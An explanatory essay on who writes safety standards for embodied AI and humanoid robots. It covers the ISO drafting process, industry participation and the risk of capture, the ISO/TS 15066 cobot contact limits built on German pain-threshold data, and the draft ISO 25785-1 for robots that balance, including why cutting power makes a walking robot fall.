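# Who Writes the Safety Standards for Embodied AI

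## What a robot safety standard is, who writes it and when it binds

A robot safety standard is a published set of technical requirements for building, testing or installing a robot so that it does not injure people. Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish the standards, but committees of outside experts write them. Many of those experts work for deployers, meaning companies that make robots or put them into commercial use. Most standards are voluntary when published. They gain force later, if at all, when a legislature, a court, an insurer or a large customer relies on them.

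Humanoid robots show what such a committee has to settle. Cutting the power usually makes a fixed industrial arm safe. A two-legged humanoid needs its motors to keep its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall, and Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that the fall may do more harm than the hazard that prompted the stop. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, put the average model at 163 cm and 66 kg, heavy enough to trap a toddler or an elderly person underneath. Their study group, which worked under the engineers' association IEEE, found that most existing robot standards assume machines that stand stably by themselves. The committee therefore has to decide what a humanoid must do when a person steps in front of it, which might be to crouch, sit, or stand still with its motors running. It also has to decide how fast the robot must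 do this and how often it may fail.

Decisions on safety standards for humanoid robots are late. Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, complained at a trade show that the industry lacked even a red emergency-stop button, as Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025) reported. Standards bodies used to wait until a robot had reached the market before writing a standard for it. Aaron Prather, who chaired the IEEE humanoid study group, argued in ANSI's *IEEE Announces Study Group to Focus on Humanoid Robots Standards Needs* (2024) that humanoids were developing too quickly for that.

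### Learned behavior and the limits of inspection

Embodied AI is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a humanoid or an automated vehicle. Much of what these machines do is learned behavior, which comes from a model trained on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Learned behavior is harder to check than written rules. If a programmer has written that an arm must slow down whenever a scanner detects a person within two meters, an inspector can read that line of code, check that nothing overrides it, and test the arm on either side of the two-meter mark. In a trained model, the same behavior depends on millions or billions of numerical parameters, so the inspector has no such line to read and can only test the robot in a sample of situations and guess how it will behave in the rest. Further training may also change how it behaves.

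The situations are also hard to list in advance, because the danger of an action depends on its surroundings. *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine over a mug but not over someone's hand. Roberts and Ziosi write in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that some relevant properties of an AI product may emerge only after deployment, when people start to interact with it. They were writing about language models, but the difficulty is, if anything, worse for robots, which act physically on their surroundings.

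Engineers can tolerate much of this in a fixed arm because they put the safety functions (those whose failure can immediately increase the risk of injury) in a separate, much simpler system that can cut the power whatever the model commands. A balancing robot lacks this easy fallback because its safe state depends on control software that keeps working. If a learned model also does the balancing, the robot's safety depends on the component that is hardest to inspect.

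### From proposal to publication

ISO is a federation of national standards bodies, one per country. It shares its drafting rules with its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The stages described here follow the current procedures in Part 1 of the ISO/IEC *Directives* (2026). The technical committee responsible for robot standards is ISO/TC 299. ISO lists 33 countries as participating members of this committee, which have a duty to vote, and ten as observers, which may comment. The committee has published 34 standards and has 23 more in development.

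A new standard begins with a proposal, usually from a national body. The participating members vote on it, normally over 12 weeks. It passes if two-thirds of those voting approve and, in a committee of this size, at least five of them promise experts to do the work. A no vote counts only if the country gives its reasons.

The experts then form a working group, or join an existing one, and write a working draft. Novanta, which supplies robot components, has people in the working group on balancing robots. Its *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* describes manufacturers, safety engineers and technical experts debating the wording for several days at a time, and smaller subgroups refining proposals between meetings. Nobody outside the group has a vote at this stage. Later participants respond to an existing text, which gives the drafters an advantage that isn't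 reflected in the voting rules. A planned general standard on safety requirements common to industrial and service robots was still a working draft when ISO last described it.

The committee draft comes next. National bodies have at least eight weeks to send comments, and the committee must respond to every one. The committee then revises the draft until the chair judges that the members have reached consensus. The chair may skip this stage if the working group already agrees, unless that could compromise consensus or quality. The standard for industrial robots that ISO says "could become unstable in the absence of power" was at the committee stage in June 2026.

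At the enquiry stage, the draft goes to all national bodies, including those that stayed out of the committee, for a 12-week vote. ISO expects each body to consult as widely as possible in its own country and to base its vote on the comments it receives. A trade union or patients' group without a seat may be seeing the draft for the first time. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. ISO doesn't count abstentions or negative votes submitted without technical comments, so an objector whose real complaint is about who bears the risk has to restate it as a technical objection.

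If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise a final draft goes out for a six-week vote under the same thresholds, and nobody may change its technical content. ISO cancels a project that has not reached the final vote within 36 months, though it may grant one extension of up to a year. Novanta dates the start of the balancing-robot standard to July 2025, so its deadline without an extension is mid-2028. A committee that cannot agree in time may publish a Technical Specification instead. This lesser document needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members voting, and it can still contain requirements.

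### Who sits, who pays and what consensus means

National bodies nominate the experts in a working group, who then act in a personal capacity and not as delegates. ISO tells working-group leaders that each expert has one voice in the group and each participating country has one vote in the committee above it. Certain outside organizations can also send people. ISO/TC 299 has four such partners: a European robotics association, the International Federation of Robotics, IEEE, and a world federation of engineering organizations. None of them is a consumer group or a trade union, but consumers may still be represented, because ISO relies on Consumers International and on consumer representatives in the national committees, whom a national delegation may include. Outsiders can seldom check who takes part in drafting. Roberts and Ziosi found very little public data on this, so they turned to interviews.

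Who takes part in writing standards depends a good deal on money. ISO estimates that its central office in Geneva accounts for only about a fifth of the cost of its work. The organizations that run projects or lend experts bear the rest, in travel and working hours. A robot maker can treat this as a business expense, but a charity may have to give up one of its few staff.

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people with expertise in AI standards, one of whom estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five hours. Some described companies placing experts in several national committees at once, which is useful where each country has a single vote. But some leading AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely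 absent. The interviews were about fairness in language models, so they are better evidence about ISO's procedures than about robotics.

Companies are open about why they take part in writing standards. On ISO's recruiting page, *Get involved*, an executive of the chemicals and drugs company Bayer gives two reasons: to contribute expertise, and to "ensure that our interests gain attention".

The committee must then reach consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". This doesn't require unanimity. The committee's leadership decides, case by case, which interests are concerned and whether an objector is an important part of them. If the objector is, the leaders must try in good faith to resolve the objection, but they need not succeed, and the objector has no veto. Otherwise, they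 record the objection and proceed. Suppose one occupational physician objects for two years to a limit on impact force that thirty manufacturers accept. The chair could properly declare consensus, and the physician's side could only appeal. It would be much harder for the chair to declare consensus if the thirty manufacturers objected to a limit the physician wanted.

### "Shall" and "should"

How strictly a clause binds depends on its verb. Under the drafting rules of ISO/IEC (2021), "shall" marks a requirement, which a maker has to meet to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, which is optional, and "may" gives permission. Drafters use "must" only for constraints from outside the document, such as laws of nature or conditions in a particular country.

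A hypothetical standard might say, "The robot shall reach a stable posture within two seconds of a stop command." If "shall" were changed to "should", the sentence would only be advice, and a robot that took ten seconds would still conform. KAN (2015), a German body that deals with occupational safety in standards, warned that a careless choice of verb leaves unintended room for interpretation. A committee can also choose a verb deliberately to leave such room, and comparing the verbs in successive drafts can show whether it softened the text.

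A second drafting rule, which matters as much for learned behavior, is that committees may include only requirements that somebody can verify objectively. This excludes phrases such as "sufficiently strong" and any requirement on a product's reliability that no known test can confirm in a reasonably short time. Where possible, drafters should also specify performance and leave the design open. In the rules' example, a standard for a table should set the loads the table has to withstand, not prescribe four wooden legs.

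These sensible rules protect makers from arbitrary judgments, but they leave a gap where no test exists yet. If nobody knows how to measure whether a humanoid will keep its footing in a crowded warehouse aisle, a committee cannot properly require that it does. The committee can only require things it can check, such as a hazard analysis on file or a warning in the manual. Prather and Keller name stability as the area that most urgently needs performance measures and ways to validate safety. Whoever develops those tests will have a large influence on what later standards can require.

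### How a voluntary text comes to bind

A standard from ISO or IEC imposes no obligation by itself, as both organizations state in their drafting rules. It can become binding in four ways.

The most direct way to make a standard binding is for a government to issue it as mandatory. China marks its mandatory standards GB, and nobody may sell a product that doesn't meet the ones that apply to it. It marks recommended standards GB/T, and these are not binding on their own.

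A law can also cite a standard that another body wrote. Roberts and Ziosi say this practice is widespread because it lets regulators use outside technical expertise without rewriting long specifications. If the law cites a dated edition, legislators could have read the text they adopted, but if it cites whatever edition is current, the standards committee can later change the legal duty without going back to the legislature.

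European law mostly takes a less strict approach, called the presumption of conformity. The legislature sets general requirements, and a maker who follows a harmonized standard (one that the European Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal) may presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. Makers may comply in another way, but they must then prove compliance themselves, and few will want the expense. This approach extends to learned behavior through the EU's new Machinery Regulation. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) explains that the regulation covers robot autonomy and systems with self-evolving behavior.

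The last route needs no legislation on robots. After an injury, a court may ask what a reasonably careful maker or employer would have done, and a published standard is a convenient answer. Conformity will often help the defendant but doesn't guarantee a win. Insurers can make conformity a condition of cover, and buyers can write it into contracts. Roberts and Ziosi note that a customer with a large enough share of a market can change the conduct of all its suppliers by demanding certificates. This route matters most where the law is general and the detail comes from industry. The United States, for example, has a workplace safety statute from 1970 and robot standards that an industry association has helped to develop since 1974, according to Schneier on Security's *Robots Are Already Killing People* (2023).

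These routes can combine. A committee may write a recommended standard as advice, and a ministry or a court may turn that advice into a duty a few years later. This is one reason it matters who sits on the committee, even while the standard is still voluntary.

### Capture, and three tests for a standard

People fear capture, in which a rule-making process serves the firms it should constrain at the expense of the people it should protect. The accusation tends to conflate the claims that firms hold most of the seats, that the text favors them, and that people are less safe as a result. A membership roster can establish only the first claim. To show that a text favors firms, a critic has to compare it with earlier drafts, with the comments that the committee turned down, or with what a differently composed committee wrote about a similar machine. To show that people are less safe, the critic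 needs injuries, or strong grounds to expect them, and some view of what would have happened otherwise, since the alternative to a lenient standard may be no standard. Prather and Keller expect that without dedicated standards the humanoid market will either go ahead without adequate assurance of safety or stall.

A firm that has already paid for good sensors gains from a rule that forces cheaper rivals to buy them, so a committee full of manufacturers may write a strict standard out of self-interest. Makers and users of robots also want different things, since the user's own employees stand next to the machine. Firms have knowledge that others lack, because they hold the records of how their robots fail and own the equipment to test them. ISO makes roughly this argument when it praises experts with practical knowledge from the field. A committee without these firms might well write requirements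 that no one could meet or measure.

Roberts and Ziosi argue that firms readily write standards that let their products work together, because every firm benefits, but have weaker reasons to write robust standards that limit harm to outsiders unless somebody presses them to. This seems to me to apply to products as much as to AI.

Robot safety is mostly a matter of limiting harm, but a maker also loses sales when its robot injures a customer's worker, so makers have a weak commercial incentive to support safety. In their drafting rules, ISO/IEC instruct committees to take current market conditions into account, and acknowledge a tension between what is technically feasible and what the market will pay for. Committees are therefore expected to give some weight to cost, and a standard that does so is not proof that industry has captured the committee.

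Anyone can put three tests to a standard, whoever wrote it.

- **Strong:** does it demand more than firms already do? The comparison should be with practice at the time of drafting. A text that writes down what the best firms do asks nothing of them, but it may still force the others to catch up, so a good answer names the firms that have to change and what they have to change.
- **Testable:** would two laboratories, with the same robot and the same text, reach the same verdict? This is harder to satisfy than the drafting rule on verification. Any inspector can verify that a maker has a risk assessment on file, yet two inspectors may disagree about whether it is any good. Committees do have time to find out, since ISO/IEC stop the 36-month clock while laboratories try out a method against one another.
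- **Enforceable:** who can stop a sale or a use? A market authority may be able to withdraw a product, a labor inspector to shut down a workplace, and a buyer to refuse delivery. ISO can do none of these things. It also matters whether the person with the power would ever learn of a failure, which is less likely when the maker checks its own product than when an independent body does.

How much a standard demands is separate from how easily it can be tested. A clause requiring that a humanoid never fall on a person would demand a lot, but no laboratory could confirm compliance before the robot went on sale. A clause on the color of the stop button would be easy to test, but most makers would already meet it.

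## Contact limits for collaborative robots

Factories used to protect workers from robots by keeping the two apart, usually with a fence. A collaborative robot, or cobot, is a fairly light arm that works next to people without a fence, so it will sometimes hit someone. ISO set numerical limits on how hard it may hit them in *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), a Technical Specification better known as ISO/TS 15066.

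Several cobot makers, including the Danish firm Universal Robots, sat on the committee that wrote the ISO guidelines, according to Plastics Machinery Manufacturing's *ISO publishes new guidelines on cobot design*. The committee still produced a specific table of forces and pressures for each region of the body, which anyone with the right instrument can check.

The specification covers four ways for a person and a robot to share a space. The robot may stop when a person enters, follow the person's hand, or slow down as the person gets closer. Under the fourth, called power and force limiting, a moving robot may touch a person as long as the contact stays below set limits. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the force limits, which include 140 newtons (N) for the chest, about the weight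 of a 14 kg load, and 65 N for the face. These limits apply to sustained contact, such as when a robot pins someone against a bench. If the contact lasts under half a second and the person can recoil, the specification generally allows twice as much force, or 280 N on the chest. According to slides from the German research institute Fraunhofer IFF (2019), the specification allows no such brief impacts to the head or neck.

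### The insurers' pain study

Much of the evidence came from the organizations that pay when a worker gets hurt. German employers have to insure their staff with statutory accident insurers, which cover treatment, rehabilitation and pensions. The insurers' umbrella association is the DGUV, and its institute for workplace safety is the IFA. In 2009 the insurers published their own cobot limits, drawn from a literature review. *Kollaborierende Roboter* (Muttray, Melia and colleagues, 2014) quotes the principle behind them: a contact must not cause bleeding wounds, fractures or other lasting damage to the skeleton. A contact could meet this requirement and still be quite painful. The paper also warns that the limits could only be a rough guide, because so little was known about how such collisions affect people.

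The DGUV then paid for better data. Between 2011 and 2014, Muttray and colleagues at the University of Mainz measured how much pressure it takes to cause pain in 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metalworkers. According to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, a test jig held each volunteer still while a machine developed by the IFA pressed a small probe with rounded edges against the body with steadily rising force. The researchers recorded the force at which the pressure began to hurt, and a film on the probe recorded the peak pressure. They tested 29 points on the body in three rounds and took 12,047 measurements in all.

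Pain thresholds varied widely from person to person. At the chewing muscle the median was 15 N, but a tenth of the volunteers felt pain at 9 N or less and another tenth only at 26 N or more. At the pad of the index finger the median was 58 N, and the corresponding figures were 35 N and 102 N. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds than the others, and age made little difference. Ten volunteers got small bruises, 16 in all. The researchers concluded that the pain threshold is a safe limit for squeezing healthy people, but cautioned against simply applying it to sick people.

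The insurers' expert committee for woodworking and metalworking, part of the DGUV, handles robotics. It was active on the ISO committee and had commissioned research together with the IFA, according to KANBrief (2014). The data were therefore independent of the robot makers, but not of the ISO committee.

The committee had to turn a wide spread of pain thresholds into a single limit for each body point. It used the 75th percentile, according to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, a later study by researchers at Fraunhofer IFF, a university surgery department and one of the insurers. About three quarters of the volunteers had already felt pain by the time the pressure reached the limit, so a contact at the limit may well hurt. A stricter committee could have picked the 10th percentile from the same data.

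The Mainz measurements also support only some of the table's limits, because they cover only pressure from a fairly sharp part that squeezes the body. The force limits for blunt contact, including the one for the chest, came from the literature, and *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* calls them preliminary. The study tested 112 people with both a slow press and a swinging pendulum. For blunt contact, the ratio between the two pain thresholds ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 depending on the body point, so ISO's doubling of the limits for brief knocks looks too generous in some places and too strict in others.

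### From a force to a speed

An engineer cannot simply program a robot to hit people with no more than 280 N. The engineer can limit its speed, however, and the specification includes a model for converting one into the other, which Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, reconstruct step by step. The robot and the part of the body it strikes are two masses, and the soft tissue between them is a spring with stiffness k. When the robot arrives at speed v, the spring shortens until both masses are moving together. At that moment it holds an energy of

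½ μv², where 1/μ = 1/m(robot) + 1/m(body).

A spring under a force F holds an energy of F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives the highest speed that keeps the force within the limit:

v = F / √(μk).

ISO's simple rule for a robot's effective mass is its load plus half the mass of its moving parts, so an arm with 30 kg of moving parts carrying 5 kg has an effective mass of 20 kg. The table gives the chest a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 N/mm, or 25,000 N/m. If the arm briefly hits the chest, μ = (20 × 40)/(20 + 40) = 13.3 kg and √(μk) is about 577, so the 280 N limit allows a speed of v = 280/577, or about 0.49 m/s. That is slower than a stroll and close to the 0.5 m/s figure in China's humanoid standard. In the model, a collision at that speed puts about 1.6 joules into the chest and compresses it by 11 mm.

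The allowable speed depends heavily on whether the person can move away. The speeds below are for the same 20 kg robot and use the limits for brief contact and the body values that Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi reproduce. A trapped body part can't recoil, so it acts as if it had infinite mass.

| Body region | Force limit | Stiffness | Mass | Speed if free | Speed if trapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
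| Chest | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.49 m/s | 0.40 m/s |
| Abdomen | 220 N | 10 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.60 m/s | 0.49 m/s |
| Upper arm | 300 N | 30 N/mm | 3 kg | 1.07 m/s | 0.39 m/s |
| Hand | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.34 m/s | 0.23 m/s |

A robot may hit a free hand almost six times as fast as a trapped one, because the free hand moves aside on impact. But hands near a robot are often resting on a table or holding a part in place. Zanella and colleagues note that ISO's speed model does not treat the trapped case separately, and they recommend modeling the trapped hand as having infinite mass.

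ISO/TS 15066 also defines the two kinds of contact inconsistently. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) found that it first distinguishes them by whether the body part is trapped, and later adds how long the contact lasts. A cobot that pins a hand and backs off within half a second fits neither of the later definitions. Kirschner and colleagues also drove commercial cobots into a measuring device at speeds they had calculated for a trapped hand. A Techman robot hit with 427 N where the formula predicted 280 N. For a person's back, the formula mostly overestimated the force, often by more than 100 N.

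### Measuring a collision

A laboratory can measure the collision directly instead of relying on the formula. The instrument is a force sensor on a spring about as stiff as the relevant body part, with a rubbery pad on top to imitate soft tissue. A technician places it where the robot might hit someone, runs the robot into it at working speed, and compares the readings with one limit for the first half second and another for the time after that. A pressure-sensitive film measures the pressure. ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications* (2023) describes how to take both measurements and what characteristics the instruments need.

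Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, made 2,250 such measurements on three robots. Their instrument took 1,000 readings a second with an error of at most 3 N. In some cases a robot stayed within the force limit at up to four times the speed that ISO's formula allows. A lot depended on the padding, the direction of impact and the robot's stop settings, and so they consider measurements on site indispensable. (Two of the authors worked for the company behind the padding.)

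The limit therefore does well on testability. Two laboratories that run the same robot into the same instrument at the same spot should get nearly the same number. They may still disagree about which spots to test and, given the muddled definitions, which limit applies. Their results would agree less if they relied on calculation. Svarny and colleagues' figures imply an effective mass of 15 kg for an unloaded UR10e, a Universal Robots model, while Kirschner and colleagues arrived at 10.9 kg using the maker's own data. That difference changes the permitted speed for a trapped hand by about 17%.

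Measuring takes time, however. Kirschner and colleagues needed about 50 minutes to find a compliant speed for one contact point and one body part. They estimate that three points and two body parts would take more than five hours, and somebody has to repeat the work whenever the installation changes.

### Into ISO 10218:2025

In 2025 ISO moved most of the specification into ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, which the United States has since adopted. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the finished installation, usually built by a separate company called an integrator. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025) describes the new edition as the first major revision since 2011, after nearly eight years of work. The edition makes the requirements for safety functions explicit, sorts robots into classes with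 their own test methods, and adds cybersecurity requirements. Roberta Nelson Shea, global technical compliance officer at Universal Robots, was the working group's convenor.

Part 2 no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because only a whole application can be safe for contact. Nelson Shea, then at the automation company Rockwell, had made the same point years earlier in his slides *Collaborative Robot Technical Specification ISO/TS 15066 Update*, arguing that even a "wimpy" robot is unacceptable if its job is to juggle knives.

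Zanella and colleagues report that the contact limits passed into Part 2 unchanged. They are in Annex M, which the contents list of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) marks as informative, along with the annex on validating such applications. The annex on how far a robot must stay from people is normative, which means that it contains requirements. An integrator who used other contact limits would therefore not automatically breach the standard, though an inspector would surely ask where they came from. This could matter in Europe, because the European edition, which the Slovak standards office published as *STN EN ISO 10218-2* (2025), ties the presumption of conformity to the normative clauses.

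### What the limits leave out

The limits apply to blunt or moderately sharp contact. ISO/TS 15066 tells integrators to avoid sharp contact altogether, so it gives no limit for a blade or a needle. Even with an ordinary gripper, a smaller contact area means more pressure for the same force.

The limits don't cover falls either, and ISO's test methods explicitly exclude them. This omission hardly matters for an arm bolted to the floor. But when a humanoid falls on somebody, gravity determines much of the impact speed, so limiting the motors' speed won't prevent the injury.

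The pain data also do not cover children. The youngest volunteer in Mainz was 18, and ISO 10218 applies to workplaces closed to the public, where the operators are working adults. A company that wants to sell a home robot can use the same measuring method, but it has no comparable pain data for a four-year-old.

Contact limits are harder to test when a learned policy, meaning a trained model, generates the robot's motions. The force limit still applies, since 280 N on the chest has the same effect whether a programmer or a model produced the motion. A technician can inspect a programmed path for places where it might contact a hand, but a policy may take a new path each time, so there is no fixed list of places to test. The robot's effective mass also depends on its posture, so a speed that is acceptable in one posture can be too fast in another.

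One answer is to assume the worst collision everywhere and cap the speed with a safety function that the model can't override, but the robot is then slow even when nobody is near. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes an alternative from earlier research, in which the robot switches between limiting its contact force and keeping its distance, depending on how close the person is. Neither method is enough if the model has the robot pick up a screwdriver. The tool changes the shape of the contact and adds mass, so someone would also have to restrict what the robot may hold.

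### Is pain the right threshold?

The usual complaint about a pain limit is that it makes robots slow. Demaitre (2016) reported it in *Fraunhofer IFF Robots Punch People for Research*, the month ISO/TS 15066 came out. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* later cited early findings that bruising or swelling from blunt contact begins at about three times the force that first causes pain. Permitted speed rises in proportion to force, so a limit at the onset of injury would let the robot in the example approach a chest at about 1.5 m/s instead of 0.49 m/s. If the lower limit prevents only momentary discomfort, it sacrifices a lot of productivity for a small benefit.

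But the evidence on injury is thin. Researchers can ask a hundred volunteers when something starts to hurt, but few ethics committees would approve bruising a hundred people at 29 points each. Tests on cadavers and animals usually involve far more violent loads. The margin may also be smaller than threefold in places. DGUV considers pain thresholds generally close to the onset of injury, and some of the Mainz volunteers bruised in tests that stopped when the pressure began to hurt. For now, pain seems the better basis for limits, mainly because it is the lowest level of harm that anyone has measured over most of the body.

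Kirschner and colleagues raise the more basic objection that pain isn't the same as harm. A risk assessment has to consider how severe an injury could be, which a pain threshold doesn't indicate. If a robot exceeds the limit by half, the table doesn't show whether to expect a bruise or a broken finger. Engineers can still design robots to stay below the limit, but they need other data to judge what happens if a robot exceeds it. The table also covers only single contacts, so it doesn't show when repeated contact that is painless at first becomes painful, a question Nelson Shea raised in slides.

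Universal Robots publicly accepted the limits. Its chief technology officer, Esben Østergaard, told Drives & Controls that "the world needs a conservative approach towards robot safety" and said he looked forward to further research. ISO had said in 2016 that it expected the values to change. Work on a successor to the thresholds began in June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body.

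### Why a number was possible

Robot makers had a reason to want a contact limit. Without one, a customer who removed the fence had little to show an inspector or an insurer. ISO/TS 15066 gave customers a recognized way to use cobots in factories, but restricted the robots' speed. Makers probably found this easier to accept than a restriction alone. The limit was also fairly strong, since an integrator whose robot hit too hard had to slow it down, pad it or keep people away.

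The insurers had already published their own limits in 2009. A robot maker that blocked agreement at ISO would still have faced those limits in Germany, so the likely alternative to an international limit was a German one. The insurers could also afford a three-year study and years of committee meetings, which few charities or unions can. They save money when fewer workers get hurt, so their interests differ from those of a company that sells robots. They aren't neutral, though, because employers fund them and some of those employers want faster robots.

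The independent data mattered most for the pressure limits. Makers would have found it hard to dismiss 12,047 measurements that they had neither paid for nor carried out. But the committee also set blunt-force limits without such a study, so good data can't be the whole explanation. Turning the data into limits also required judgment, particularly in choosing the percentile and doubling the limits for brief contact. An interested party could have influenced either decision without changing the measurements.

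It also helped that anyone can measure force and pressure from outside the robot. The committee could agree on how hard a robot may press on a person's chest without agreeing on how to build or program the robot, and a laboratory can test a robot against that limit without seeing its software. This is still true when a learned policy controls the robot, but the worst collision is then much harder to find.

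## The draft international standard for robots that balance

The cobot limits don't cover falls. ISO is writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for machines that can fall over. It will cover industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which need working motors and control software to stay upright. Humanoids are the best-known example, but the category also includes four-legged robots and wheeled robots that balance.

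The ISO group drafting the standard has less to work from than the cobot committee, which could draw on the German insurers' pain study and set limits that any laboratory could check with a force sensor. Nobody has yet agreed on what to measure for balance. Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards* proposes that ASTM, IEEE and the US measurement institute NIST work out how to measure stability, while ISO and its American member ANSI set rules for what a robot does when it loses its balance. ISO has already started on its part, although the measurements do not exist yet.

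### From proposal to committee draft

National bodies were considering the proposal in spring 2025. In Britain, the manufacturing trade association MTA circulated it and invited comments until 12 April. According to the proposal, balancing robots were already working in industrial facilities and no ISO standard covered them. The standard for driverless trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, and the standard for personal care robots does not apply to industrial sites.

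According to ISO, comments on a working draft closed on 21 June 2025, shortly before the July start that Novanta gives, so the group probably already had a draft when it began. In January 2026 DIN, the German standards body, opened a project to adopt the result as a European standard (*Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*). By June 2026 ISO had begun consulting its members on the committee draft, which is the latest stage on public record. The enquiry vote and probably a final vote are still to come. A second part, on integrating these robots into a workplace, will follow separately.

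Humanoid robots may be working outside fences before the standard is finished. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expected them to start within 18 months, or by about April 2028. The deadline for the standard is mid-2028, unless it is extended. Koetsier names Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics and the Norwegian-American company 1X among the makers that already have large pre-orders.

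### Who is in the working group

Two of those three companies lead the drafting. Federico Vicentini, head of product safety at Boston Dynamics, chairs the working group, and Kevin Reese of Agility Robotics is project leader. Tech Briefs lists both men as leaders of the US delegation, together with Carole Franklin of A3, the American robotics trade association.

Their employers have a good commercial reason to want a standard. Melonee Wise, then at Agility, told the same trade show that humanoids could expand quickly into new markets only if they became "cooperatively safe", meaning able to share a space with people without handling the same objects. She said there were none in 2025. A maker in this position needs a standard that is strict enough for factory inspectors to trust but that its own robot can meet soon.

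Less is known about the other members. Werner reported in *Global Initiative Plans ISO Safety Standards for Humanoid Robots* that 40 to 50 experts attended a meeting in Barcelona. Novanta says one benefit of taking part is learning early about market expectations and regulation. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) announced that two of its engineers had joined through A3 and that both are also members of the group on service robots.

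ISO lists the member countries, working groups and partner organizations, but not the individual experts or their employers. Outsiders learn who the experts are mostly from press releases, which companies are more likely to issue than labor inspectorates are. The known names therefore don't show that everyone in the group works for industry, and nobody outside the group can calculate what share of its members work for robot makers.

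Countries vote on the draft, so the working group doesn't make the final decision. If all 33 participating members vote at the enquiry stage and nobody else does, nine negative votes with technical reasons are enough to stop it. How well the vote checks the working group depends on who sits on the national committees.

Ireland's standards body does publish a list. NSAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) names 27 organizations on the national robotics committee. Thirteen are companies, including the robot makers ABB and KUKA, and eight are universities. The committee has one safety regulator, the Health & Safety Authority, and no trade union or consumer group. Some of the companies, such as the lens maker Essilor, presumably use robots rather than sell them. The committee voted in 17 of the 28 international ballots of 2025. Ireland is only one small country, but a vote by its committee would involve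 a regulator and some robot users, though no workers' representatives.

### Factories only

The standard will apply where the employer excludes the public or restricts its access, such as in a warehouse, but not in a supermarket during opening hours. It also won't cover some industrial hazards, such as work in freezers or explosive atmospheres, or inherently dangerous loads, such as acid or molten metal. A sister ISO standard, ISO 26058-1, will cover wheeled robots that don't need to balance.

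Under its published wording, the standard won't cover a robot if an operator alone controls its speed and direction of travel. This exclusion could matter more than it seems to, because a humanoid that someone steers from another room may still balance by software, and it falls just as heavily as one that steers itself. A maker couldn't use the exclusion for a robot that steers itself part of the time.

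ISO 13482 is the relevant standard for robots in homes, shops and other public places. The current edition, from ISO (2014), covers three kinds of personal care robot: mobile servants, physical assistants and machines that carry people. A revision will extend it to personal and commercial service robots and drop the clauses on carrying people. National bodies voted on the draft between August and November 2024. ISO registered the final text in July 2025, and in June 2026 it was still awaiting formal approval.

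The contents list of the draft that the Slovenian institute SIST (2024) circulated includes clauses on instability while traveling, while carrying loads and during collisions, and a binding annex on how reliable the safety functions must be. The clause on autonomous decisions takes up about a page, and the one on stability control starts on the same page as three others. According to a footnote, users of two older standards, on safeguard distances and ergonomics, should consider whether the numbers suit elderly people and children.

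Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at a South Korean research institute, objects to the revision in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). People change their behavior in response to a robot, and the robot then responds to the change, so Lee argues that a maker can't establish safety by testing the robot alone. Lee complains that the revision mentions the hazards this creates but gives no binding criteria or test methods for them. The 2024 draft has a subclause on verification for nearly every hazard, but Lee seems to be right about these ones. The annexes with example evaluation methods cover braking distance and boarding a lift, and neither would help a laboratory find out what happens when a frail person grabs the robot's arm for support.

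Lee also says that the groups writing the text do not systematically include the people it most affects, especially older adults. The convenor comes from research and chairs an association for climbing and walking robots, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering. But the proposal for the revision, published by BSI, the British standards body, promised to draw on useful knowledge from the sellers, making full use of manufacturers' experience with certification and reflecting "the limits of the robot parts market".

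### Why the stop button doesn't work

When somebody presses the emergency stop on an ordinary machine, a safety controller registers the signal and heavy-duty switches called contactors cut power to the motors. The machine then coasts or brakes to a standstill. This is a category 0 stop. In a category 1 stop, the motors bring the machine to rest before losing power, and in a category 2 stop, the power stays on. ISO's existing emergency-stop standard accepts only categories 0 and 1.

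A walking robot spends much of its time on one foot, with its weight moving toward where the other foot will land, so it can't freeze mid-step. To stop, it has to put the foot down, absorb its momentum, perhaps take another step, and then keep its joints working to stay up. If it loses power at any point in this sequence, it collapses.

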